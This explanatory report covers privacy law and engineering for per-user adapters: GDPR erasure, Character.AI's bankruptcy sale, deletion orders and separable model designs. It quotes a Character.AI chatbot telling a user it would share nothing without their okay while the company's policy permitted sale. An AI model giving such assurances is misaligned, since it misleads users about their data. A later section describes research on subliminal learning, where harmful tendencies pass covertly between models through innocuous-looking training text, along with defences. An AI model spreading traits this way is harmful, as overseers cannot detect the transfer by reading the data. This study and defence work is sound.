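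An age limit also doesn't remove data the company already has. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). When the company later put its user accounts up for sale, more than 2.1 million of the 21 million in the United States belonged to minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company failed to obtain verifiable parental consent for children under 13 and used their personal disclosures to improve its model.

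The simplest policy for the example service is not to train copies for anyone under 18. If the provider discovers that an existing user is a minor, it should stop both training and loading that user's adapter.

### When the company changes hands

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell substantially all its assets free of existing claims. It had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted by Constantin), but the same policy permitted transfers of personal information if the company was sold.

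The US Trustee, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while trying to sell its assets. When asked whether conversations were private, a chatbot on the platform replied that it wouldn't share anything "unless you give the okay".

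The purchase contract of 16 November was written to avoid asking users again. It required a court order approving the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI also made promises to the buyer about the privacy consents it had obtained, but those promises lapse when the sale closes.

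Forty-two attorneys general objected that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests. An analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the old policy would bind the buyer, who could change it if users agreed. If specialists disagree about what the policy means after a sale, it is hard to argue that users gave informed consent to the sale of their data.

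On 2 December, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million (Character.AI Team, 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). User data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, but the accounts and associated data of under-18s will not. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The deal still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

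The buyer also gets the AI models, and Character.AI has used chats to train its models. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that deleting children's conversations doesn't necessarily remove what the models learned from them. The attorneys general cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy such models. WW International, for instance, had to destroy any models it had built from data that its Kurbo programme collected from children under 13. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are complete, they could help the court identify the affected models.

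A sale of the example service would include a million adapters, each linked to one person. In Europe, Recital 42 of the GDPR requires users to know at least who the controller is and what the data are for. If investors buy the company's shares, the controller stays the same. If a buyer takes only the assets, it becomes a new controller, needs its own legal basis and can't assume that the old consent covers it. *The New Distressed Asset*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, warns that a sale through a US bankruptcy court may not override GDPR obligations, and that the buyer may still face enforcement.

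### A consent screen for the example service

The service would show this screen before the first night of training, under the provider's name and contact details, with every switch off and every box empty.

| Line on the screen | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Switch:** Every night, train a model that only I use on my conversations, documents and feedback, to answer my questions and write in my style. | This describes specific data and purposes. The user has to turn it on, because a preset switch isn't consent. |
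| **Box:** This includes what I write about my health, politics, religion or sex life. My model may also guess such things, and guess wrong. | Sensitive data need explicit consent, and users may not expect inferences. |
| **Switch:** Use my conversations to improve the model everyone shares. I can stop this later, but you may not be able to remove what it has learned. | This is a separate operation, and withdrawal has less effect here than it does for a personal copy. |
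| **Switch:** Keep my conversations for 12 months so that you can retrain my model. Without them, you may have to reset it to remove one conversation. | Storage has its own risks, and refusing it has a cost that users should know about. |
| If I leave everything off, I keep the assistant at the same price. | Users must be able to refuse. The law may allow a fee for the alternative, but charging nothing extra is easier to defend. |
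| I can turn any of this off here with one tap. If I turn off my model, you stop using it immediately. | Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting, and it has to cover the use of the adapter as well as further training. |
| You try to remove other people's sensitive details before training, but will miss some. I shouldn't add their medical records. | These people can't consent on this screen, and the filter isn't perfect. |
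| Training is for adults only, and you will check my age. | Ticking a box doesn't establish anyone's age, and an adapter comes close to being a personality profile. |
| You will ask me again every six months, and before using my data for anything new. | The user is agreeing to training on conversations that haven't happened yet. |
| If another company takes over the service, you will ask me before giving it my model or conversations. If I don't answer, you will delete them. | A new controller needs its own legal basis. A bankruptcy court might not enforce this promise, so the provider shouldn't describe it as a guarantee. |

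## What a deletion request obliges the provider to do

Turning off nightly training stops the service from learning from a user, but the files it has already made stay on disk until the provider deletes them. Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, lets people demand that deletion. The right covers the adapter as well as the conversations, since both are personal data.

### The procedure under Article 17

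The right to erasure applies only when a person has one of the six grounds listed in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The examples to the right apply these grounds to the invented service.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| The company no longer needs the data for their original purpose. | A user closed their account last year, and the adapter is still on disk. |
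| The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis. | A user turns off nightly training. |
| The person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing. | A colleague objects to training on messages about them. |
| The company processed the data unlawfully. | The service trained on health data without explicit consent. |
| EU or national law requires erasure. | A national law sets a maximum storage period. |
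| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent. | Someone who joined at 15 asks at 20. |

The provider may refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving, research or statistics, or legal claims. There is no exception for data that are hard to remove. A provider that wants to keep adapters for its own research would have to show that erasure would prevent or seriously impair that research, which is difficult to argue about a single adapter out of a million.

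Under certain conditions, Article 17 also requires the provider to erase data without a request, as the law firm CMS points out.

If a request arrives on 3 March, the provider must tell the user by 3 April what it has done. For a complex request it can take until 3 June, but it must explain the delay by 3 April. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within the first month and tell the user that they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. It normally can't charge a fee, and it may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. The one-month deadline is for answering, but the erasure itself must happen "without undue delay". Since the service can stop loading an adapter in seconds, using the adapter for another four weeks would be hard to defend.

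Under Article 19, the provider must also report the erasure to everyone to whom it has disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The provider must name these recipients if the user asks. For the example service, they might include the cloud company that stores the adapters and a contractor that rates conversations.

Finally, the provider must be able to prove what it did. It can log each deleted file's identifier, location and time of deletion without keeping any of the content. The provider can use this log to prove that the files are gone, but not that editing an adapter removed the targeted information.

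### What regulators found when they checked

In 2025, the EDPB coordinated an action in which 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and got answers from 764, mostly in public administration, health, education, finance and retail. Nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". About 70 percent of the organisations received fewer than ten requests a year, and many therefore had little practice.

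Several of the failures the EDPB describes would be easy to repeat with personal copies. Some organisations treated closing an account as erasure and kept the data in their internal systems. In the example service, closing the account would remove the user's login but leave all the files. One organisation assumed that personal data in emails wasn't covered by the right to erasure. Others replaced deletion with anonymisation but only masked part of the data or swapped names for codes, and a provider that only renamed adapter files would be making the same mistake.

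Half of the authorities were concerned about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for them and waited for newer backups to overwrite the old ones. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup can be inadvisable, because a backup is meant to survive an attack intact. The organisation should then record erasure requests and reapply them to any system it restores. It is unsettled how long deleted data may stay in a backup, and the EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

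Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the examples in the EDPB's report are far smaller. The Dutch authority fined a company 6,000 euros for ignoring removal requests. A Finnish parking enforcement company had to pay 70,000 euros, partly for keeping data it no longer needed.

### What the court rulings settled

The Court of Justice's main erasure cases concern records that people can read, such as search results and a telephone directory, so applying them to model weights requires some argument.

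In *Google Spain* (2014), a man objected that searches for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts. The Court held that Google was responsible for its own processing and had to remove the links from results for his name, even though the newspaper could lawfully keep the notices online. By the same logic, the provider is responsible for an adapter separately from the documents used to train it. If a user adds a public web page and later asks for its removal, the provider can't refuse to deal with the weights on the grounds that the page is still online.

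AI developers could also draw a more convenient lesson from this case, that filtering a model's output is enough. Google removed links from one kind of search but could keep the page in its index, much as an output filter blocks an answer but leaves the weights unchanged. According to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, which summarises responses to the UK data protection regulator, developers mainly argued that retraining a model to erase personal data was impractical and that filters should handle such requests. In October 2026 the regulator acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance and said it was raising the matter with the government, as Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports.

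The argument is much weaker for a personal copy. Google linked to a page that someone else published, whereas the provider holds the data itself and can delete the whole adapter without changing the base model. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam scripts, the Court also described erasure as destroying the scripts.

*GC and Others* (2019) dealt with sensitive data. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages about matters such as a sexual relationship and a criminal conviction. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but that they may check for such data after someone requests removal, since they can't vet the whole web in advance. Companies that scrape the web for training text would like the same treatment. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, explains that the EDPB's draft guidelines would allow it case by case, if four conditions hold:

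- the processing resembles that of a search engine;
- the company doesn't intend to collect sensitive data;
- it would have had real difficulty telling beforehand whether it would capture any;
- it takes measures to prevent their spread.

The example service fails at least the first of these, and probably the third, because people predictably tell a personal assistant about their health. The service can't wait for a complaint before removing sensitive data from the training set.

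In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two people asked Google to remove links to critical articles that they said contained false claims. The Court put the burden on them to supply evidence that a significant part of the information was manifestly inaccurate. They didn't need to win a court case against the publisher first, and Google didn't have to investigate for itself. The burden reflects the public's interest in finding the articles. That interest is largely absent for a personal copy of a model, because only its user can query it. The burden is also harder to meet, since someone else who suspects that the copy gives false answers about them can't see those answers.

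In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the French authority wanted Google to remove links from every version of its search engine worldwide. The Court held that EU law requires removal only from the versions for EU countries, along with measures that at least seriously discourage people in the EU from finding the links through other versions. It reasoned that other countries may balance privacy and public access to information differently. A provider can't use this ruling to justify keeping a European user's adapter on an American server, because the public in other countries has no interest in searching it.

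*Proximus* (2022) began with a telephone subscriber who asked a Belgian directory company to stop listing his number. The company removed it, but listed it again after a routine update from the subscriber's telephone operator. The Court held that the company had to pass the withdrawal on to the operator that supplied the data and to the other directories that had received them. If several companies rely on the same consent, the person needs to contact only one. The example service would therefore have to tell any partner that holds a copy of the adapter. Deleted data can also return through an update, as the subscriber's number did. If a user deletes a document from the assistant but the service still synchronises with its source folder, the next night's training can put it back.

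In *Újpest* (2024), a Budapest district had collected data from state bodies to find out who qualified for Covid-19 support, without properly informing the people concerned. The Hungarian authority ordered the district to erase the data of those who qualified but hadn't applied. The Court confirmed that authorities can order erasure without a request, wherever the data came from. This power could matter greatly for personal copies, because people who appear in someone else's chats usually don't know they do and so can't request erasure themselves.

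### Orders to delete a model

The EDPB cited *Újpest* in its 2024 Opinion on AI models. If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase part of the training data. If that part can't be erased separately, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. It must act proportionately, and can consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would remedy the breach.

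Proportionality is a strong defence against deleting a shared model that was expensive to train, but a weak one against deleting a single user's adapter, because the user still has a working assistant afterwards. An order to delete all million adapters would deprive the provider of its main product, at least for a while, but it could then retrain adapters for users whose data it may lawfully use.

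As of December 2026, no EU court or data protection authority appears to have ordered the erasure of a trained AI model under Article 17. Regulators have instead obtained changes to how companies train. In Italy, for example, OpenAI let users opt out of training, permanently delete their accounts and object through a form on its website, according to Chiara (2025). In 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies in the EU, opened an inquiry into X's use of personal data to train generative AI, according to the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

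In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". It also announced that several companies that had planned to train models on private messages users made available to AI agents had committed not to do so. A court could reject the DPC's view, and the DPC didn't distinguish between training a shared model and training an adapter for one user. But one of its concerns, that the people at the other end of a conversation don't know about the agent, applies equally to an adapter. Until this is resolved, the example service would be taking a considerable risk if it trained on emails or messages from a connected account, even with the user's consent.

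South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, went further in January 2025, when it ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored whether Apple's customers were likely to have enough money for their purchases. Another payment company, Kakao Pay, had supplied data on about 40 million users. In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to the sanctions against it, Edaily reports, but that case didn't test the order against Alipay. The order shows that a privacy regulator will require a company to destroy a trained model, though a scoring model is very different from a language model.

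Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission has obtained orders that require companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. A 2021 settlement required it to delete those photos and any facial recognition models built wholly or partly from users' pictures. The 2022 settlement with WW International over its Kurbo programme for children used similar wording and added a $1.5 million penalty.

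The American orders don't depend on whether weights are personal data. The Commission required deletion because the companies had built the models with data they had obtained or kept improperly, and it didn't have to show that anyone could extract a photo or a child's body weight from them. An order on the same terms against the example service would cover every adapter trained on such data, and the shared model too if it had been trained on that data. But both companies settled, so no court ruled on how far the remedy extends. An individual can't invoke these orders to have a model deleted and would have to rely on a state law such as California's.

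### When a court orders the provider to keep data

A litigation hold, which is a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, can conflict with a deletion request. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement argued that ChatGPT users might be deleting conversations that contained evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that a user or a privacy law required it to delete. OpenAI, which normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, objected, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

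The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose agreements ruled out storage. For everyone else, deleting a chat removed it from view, but OpenAI kept a copy. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025 after the parties reached an agreement, but it had to keep those it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

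The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so a provider can't use it to keep European users' data under an American order. The provider would probably rely instead on the exception for legal claims, which isn't limited to European courts. That exception covers only data necessary for the claim, a standard that an order to keep everything would have difficulty meeting. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data isn't enforceable in itself unless an international agreement supports it.

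An order from an EU institution is easier to reconcile with the GDPR. According to iubenda's *DPO Newsletter*, the European Commission told X to preserve all records related to its chatbot Grok until the end of 2026. If such an order has a basis in EU law and covers a user's data, the legal-obligation exception applies.

### Request 1: "Delete everything"

When a user of the example service withdraws consent and asks for complete erasure, the provider should first stop nightly training and unload the adapter. If it starts by deleting files, the next training run could create new ones.

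The provider then deletes the source data, the synthetic training data, the adapter, the 30 checkpoints and the optimiser state, and clears the caches. It instructs the cloud company to do the same. It adds the account number to a list stored separately from the backups, and checks any restored system against that list before putting the system back into use. It may keep a short record of the request, and invoices for as long as tax law requires.

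Deletion is hardest for the shared model. If the user allowed the provider to train it on their conversations, and the model can reproduce something personal about them, the request covers those weights too. The consent screen's warning that removal might not be possible doesn't cancel the user's right to erasure. The provider should at least remove the conversations from future training sets, test whether the model reproduces them and tell the user what remains. If the user complains, the authority would have to decide whether retraining or deleting the shared model is proportionate.

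### Request 2: "Forget my divorce"

A user can ask the provider to erase some data and keep the rest. The provider must first decide what the request covers. If a user asks it to erase everything about their divorce, for example, messages about the lawyer clearly belong, but messages about viewing flats, changing a child's school and sleeping badly may belong too. The provider can search the source data, show the user the passages it finds and let them choose. It then deletes the chosen passages and every synthetic text derived from them, which it can do only if it recorded which passage each text came from.

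The adapter may still have learned about the divorce. The provider can retrain it without the passages or try to edit the weights, and should run the assistant without the adapter until one of these works. If the user refused storage of their conversations, the provider may have no data for retraining. Deleting the adapter always satisfies the request as far as these weights are concerned, but the user loses everything else the adapter has learned, so the provider should ask the user first.

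Instructing the model never to mention a user's divorce would be quicker than removing the information from its weights, but it isn't erasure. It would leave the weights unchanged and create a new, readable record of the divorce. Removing only part of what the model has learned about a user can be complex enough to justify taking two extra months, as long as the provider tells the user about the extension within the first month.

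### Request 3: A friend asks to be removed

Anna learns that a friend has told the assistant about her biopsy, and asks the provider to delete her information. She isn't a customer, so the provider has no account for her. Searching a million people's private conversations for "Anna" would be a serious intrusion and would find thousands of other Annas. The provider should ask for her friend's name and for details that distinguish her, and search only the friend's account. If it can show that it still can't identify her, it may decline.

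Anna's grounds for erasure depend on what her friend wrote. If the message mentioned her biopsy, training on it was unlawful on a strict reading, so the provider must erase the information. If it said only that she is coming to dinner, she would have to object to the training, and the provider could refuse only for compelling reasons. Such reasons are hard to imagine, because the assistant can draft a dinner invitation without having trained on information about her.

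The friend also has rights and may want to keep their own chat history. Freedom of expression could justify storing what they wrote, but it is a poor justification for training on it. A reasonable outcome is for the provider to leave the messages in the history, remove Anna's details from the training data and the synthetic texts, and retrain or delete the adapter. The provider also has to stop the service from relearning those details when the friend next mentions her. A filter for this needs to store her name, so the provider should keep only the information about her that the filter requires.

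The provider must also tell Anna what it did, but a reply such as "we deleted eleven passages about your health" would reveal how much her friend had been writing about her.

### Request 4: Deletion during a lawsuit

Suppose an American court orders the provider to preserve all conversations, and a European user then asks for complete erasure. The provider should read the order narrowly. An order to preserve conversations doesn't obviously cover adapters, checkpoints or optimiser state, so the provider can delete those if its lawyers confirm that they aren't evidence. They might be evidence in a copyright case, since a German court has found that a model's weights contained song lyrics. The provider could then ask the American court whether it can keep one checkpoint instead of all 30.

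If a lawsuit requires the provider to keep data that a user has asked it to delete, the provider moves that data into separate storage that only the legal team can open. Preserving a conversation doesn't require training on it, so the nightly training job stops and the user's adapter stays unloaded, as they would without the lawsuit.

Within a month of the request, the provider must tell the user which data it has deleted and which it has kept, and why. It must also tell them that they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. If a court order forces the provider to keep data that the GDPR would require it to erase, it must ask the court to exempt European users or risk violating either the order or the GDPR. Once the order ends, the provider must delete the stored conversations without waiting for a second request.

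## Storing personal weights so that they can be deleted

The example service can delete a user's adapter without affecting anyone else because it trained the adapter only on that user's data. Deletion is difficult when several people's data have shaped the same weights, as in the shared model. A provider can avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance which files a user's data may influence. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a design based on this rule and tests whether deletion works.

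### The Separable Expert Architecture

The three researchers, who work at Microsoft AI, start from a frozen base model that all users share. They add four shared adapters of rank 32, called experts, for security, programming, data and general questions. They trained the experts on collections of instructions and answers, without any data from the system's users. For each question, a small classifier estimates how relevant each expert is, and the software computes with

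W = W_base + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + w₃B₃A₃ + w₄B₄A₄,

where the proportions w add up to 1.

Everything the system learns from a user goes into that user's own directory, which takes up 2 to 5 MB. It contains:

- a routing bias, which is one number per expert and raises the proportions of the experts that suit the user's interests;
- steering vectors, which the software adds to the model's intermediate results at layers 12, 16 and 20 to change the style of the answers, for example to make them more formal;
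- a personal adapter of rank 4, which the system trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers while all the shared weights stay frozen.

Suppose the classifier divides a question among four experts, giving 0.1 to security, 0.5 to programming and 0.2 to each of the other two, and the user has a bias of 0.6 towards security. The software adds half the bias to the security share, which raises that share to 0.4 and the total to 1.3. Dividing by the total gives 0.31 for security and 0.38 for programming. The answer therefore draws on the security expert about three times as heavily as it would for a user with no bias.

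To delete a user, the software first answers some general questions without loading the user's directory and compares the answers with stored ones from the unpersonalised system. It runs this test before deleting anything because leaving the directory unloaded has the same effect on the answers as deleting it, but can be undone. The software then overwrites the directory with zeros, removes it, and logs the time and the test result.

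### Why the file structure matters more than the test

The test compares how often each token appears in the two sets of answers. If *p* and *q* are the frequencies of a token in the new and stored answers, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of *p* log(*p*/*q*). Identical frequencies score 0. But a language model's output is partly random, so even two runs of the same model differ. Schneider and colleagues measured this noise at about 0.15 nats and let an output pass if its score was no more than twice that.

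They tested Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B on four invented users: a security expert, a casual programmer, a data analyst and a general user. With the directory left out, 82 percent of 476 outputs passed for Phi and 89 percent of 490 for Llama. These figures depend heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold, as a multiple of the noise | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
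| 1.0 | 24% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 82% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 93% | 98% |
| 3.0 | 97% | 99% |

The pass rate climbs steadily on either side of Schneider and colleagues' threshold of 0.30 nats, which doesn't support their interpretation of the scores as two distinct groups separated at that value. They see no sign of partial leakage, and the failures are probably noise, as they argue, because the system ran without the user's files. For the same reason, a 99 percent pass rate wouldn't be better evidence of deletion than an 82 percent one.

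The test also can't detect the most important failure, a programming mistake that lets a user's data into one of the experts. Both the new and the stored answers would then come from the contaminated expert, so the outputs could still pass. Schneider and colleagues call the test a sanity check and base their guarantee on the separation of the files. An outsider verifying that guarantee should therefore ask which data trained each shared file and whether the personal training program could write to any of them.

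### Limits of the design

The experiments give little evidence of how well the system would serve real people. The researchers measured style by counting keywords and found an average of 1.7 target words per answer for Phi and 0.6 for Llama. They gave each invented user a different field, which is the easiest case for showing that one user's directory doesn't affect another's answers. They also didn't test the routing bias, steering vectors and adapter separately, so it is unclear which of them produces the results.

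A larger adapter file is no harder to delete than a smaller one. The example service's rank-16 adapter is as separable as a rank-4 adapter, as long as its training never changes the shared weights. Schneider and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they describe a rank-4 adapter's modest personalisation as a sacrifice required for deletability.

As in the example service, the provider must also delete the source data, here the preference pairs and conversations. A personal adapter fits only the base model it was trained with, so the provider must regenerate every user's adapter whenever it replaces the base model. This gives the provider a reason to keep the source data.

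Keeping a person's influence in one small directory also makes it easy to steal. Anyone can download both base models in the study, so a thief could load the directory on their own computer and query the personal copy without rate limits or output filters. Ran and colleagues found that access to the base model also makes membership inference more accurate. Schneider and colleagues recommend encryption, access controls and limits on storage time. If each directory has its own encryption key, destroying the key also makes backup copies unreadable.

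### Designs that share more between users

Training a million adapters separately is expensive, and much of what they learn is the same. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* reports that 32 directions, under 1 percent of those available, accounted for 54 to 68 percent of the changes in the adapters of users who had no part in choosing those directions. Several designs learn this common structure once, from a group of users, and store only a small part for each person. What deletion involves then depends on whether a person only used the service or also helped train the shared part.

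Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, trained a second network to generate adapters. It takes a numerical summary of a user's profile and history, and a position in the model, and outputs the matrices A and B for that position. The researchers trained it so that its adapters would predict what each user did next. It can produce an adapter for a new person in a single pass, 33 times faster than training one. If the provider has kept the profile, it can reproduce a deleted adapter just as quickly.

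Studies disagree on whether generated adapters work better than individually trained ones. On a task of tagging films to match a user's habits, Tan and colleagues measured 44 percent accuracy for generated adapters and 39 percent for individually trained ones. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* reports the reverse with a different base model, with 52 percent for generated adapters and 62 percent for individually trained ones. Tan and colleagues also found that performance barely changed when they trained the generator on only a fifth of the users, although the variety of users did matter. A provider could therefore train the generator on a small, varied group who had specifically agreed to it.

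*Personalized Pieces* (2024) splits adapters from consenting "sharers" into pieces, each made up of the matrices A and B for one layer. The system assembles a new user's adapter from pieces that suit that user. If a sharer later asks for erasure, the provider has to find and rebuild every adapter that contains one of their pieces. Park, Kim and Moon (2026) object in *PRISP* that such pieces can carry private information from one user to another. The sharer's consent doesn't cover the colleagues and relatives who appear in the sharer's messages.

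LINEUP, the method that stores eight numbers per user, learns a bank of 32 small adapters from one group of people and applies it to others. For each question, it uses the person's history to shortlist adapters from the bank, then combines four of them according to the question. The eight numbers, which take up 16 bytes, make only a small adjustment to the result. Without them, accuracy on the film task fell from 64.5 to 63.4 percent. A model with no personalisation scored 47.0 percent. A provider that deleted the eight numbers but kept the history would therefore leave the personalisation almost intact.

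PRISP does not use other users' data. A generator produces a starting adapter from a description of the task, such as "tag films", and the system then trains part of it on about ten of the user's own examples. The update has the form BCA, where A stays fixed and the small matrix C starts as the identity, so training begins at the starting adapter. With so few examples, PRISP scored higher on average than an individually trained adapter. The user's own file can still leak, so Park and colleagues go too far when they say that PRISP eliminates privacy risks.

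| Design | What to delete for someone who only used the service | What remains if they also helped to train the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Separable Expert Architecture | Directory, preference pairs and conversations | Not applicable, since users don't train the shared part |
| Generated adapters | Adapter, profile and history | Their influence on the generator |
| Shared pieces | Assembled adapter and history | Their pieces, inside other people's adapters |
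| LINEUP | Eight numbers and history | Their influence on the bank and the shared corrections |
| PRISP | Trained matrices and examples | Not applicable, since users don't train the shared part |

### How a user's influence escapes the file

Even a provider that gives every user a separate file can spread its contents through ordinary engineering work:

- It trains the shared model on users' ratings and corrections. Schneider and colleagues suggest updating their experts from users' interactions as a next step, with added noise. After that, deleting a directory would no longer remove everything the system had learned from its user.
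- It trains another model on a personal copy's answers, a process called distillation. Deleting the original adapter doesn't change the new model.
- It merges several users' adapters into one. *PermDoRA* (2026) reports that the ordinary way of merging adapters was uniformly vulnerable to membership inference. If the software simply added the adapters together, the provider can subtract one again, but only while it still has the file it is supposed to delete.
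- It leaves copies in memory. The Separable Expert Architecture merges the personal adapter with the experts and clears the result later, so a copy can outlive the directory for a while.

A provider can manage these routes by recording the data and other files used to make each trained file. When a user asks for deletion, the provider can use this record to find everything derived from their data. Distillation is the easiest to overlook, because the training text may contain nothing about the user.

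### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated text. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, filtered out any reference to owls, and trained a second copy of the same model on the numbers. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. They called this subliminal learning and found that harmful tendencies could spread the same way.

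The effect also works through paraphrases, which the example service produces every night. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. They kept only the paraphrases that another model rated as faithful, then trained a fresh copy on 10,000 of them. The copy's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11. The effects for wolves and elephants were small, and the one for owls could have been chance. Even paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by 18 points. If a personal copy wrote the service's paraphrases and the provider later trained the shared model on them, reading every sentence wouldn't rule out a transfer.

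*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the model's intermediate results in a nearly constant direction, much as a steering vector does. Training on the resulting text moves the second copy in the same direction. When the researchers cancelled that shift in the trained copy, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. They also found that a model trained on the output of a steered model learns the steering vector itself, even a random one. The Separable Expert Architecture stores steering vectors in its user directories, so someone who trained a copy of the same base model on the answers the model gave a user could partly recreate a vector that the provider had deleted.

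But the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of answers with its training system prompt, but in 13 percent with an empty one. A shared model may therefore be fairly safe if its provider trains all the weights. A shared expert adapter is more exposed, especially because a commercial service tends to use the same system prompt in training and in use.

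Results vary between models too. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that training only on numbers raised the rate at which a Qwen model gave Donald Trump's name from 0.06 to 78 percent, but had almost no effect on a Ministral model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its new training tasks, though not for every animal. Transfer is much less reliable between different base models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) describes a defence that limits movement in the direction of the unwanted trait during training. It cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent, but it requires knowing which trait to look for.

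These experiments transferred preferences and tendencies, so they don't show that a fact such as the date of Anna's biopsy could be transferred through a list of numbers. But a user's opinions and habits are personal too, and a provider can't rule out that a personal copy's output carries them by searching the text for names and topics. The safer policy is to keep that output out of shared training.

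### Differential privacy and its cost

A provider that wants to train shared weights on users' data can use differential privacy, which caps the influence of any one record at a factor of *e*^ε. The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates how each training example would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model.

How much this guarantee protects a person depends on what counts as a record. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion weights, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. For someone whose text fills ten sequences, which the example service's user writes and reads in a day and a half, the bound grows from *e*² (about 7) to *e*²⁰ (about 485 million). *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) argues for treating all of a user's text as one record, which gives heavy users the same protection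 as everyone else but usually requires more noise.

Repeated training on the same user's data weakens the guarantee. Adding the ε values from each run gives a simple upper limit on the total. For a shared model trained on that data every night at ε = 0.1, the limit would reach 36.5 after a year, although more careful accounting gives a lower figure. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later processing of the finished weights can't weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. This applies to merging and distillation. A provider that advertises differential privacy should therefore state ε, δ, the definition of a record and the period covered. The US standards agency NIST has published guidance on assessing such claims in Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*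 (2025).

Differential privacy can protect data better in practice than its formal bound suggests. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of rank-16 adapters, then prompted each model with the text that had preceded them. Without protection, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 64 percent of those that had appeared ten times and Gemma-2-2B reproduced 88 percent, while Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none until they had appeared at least 20 times. With differential privacy at ε = 5, the models reproduced none in 9,600 attempts, even after 50 repetitions. When the size of each change was limited but no noise was added, Llama still reproduced all of them after 50 repetitions.

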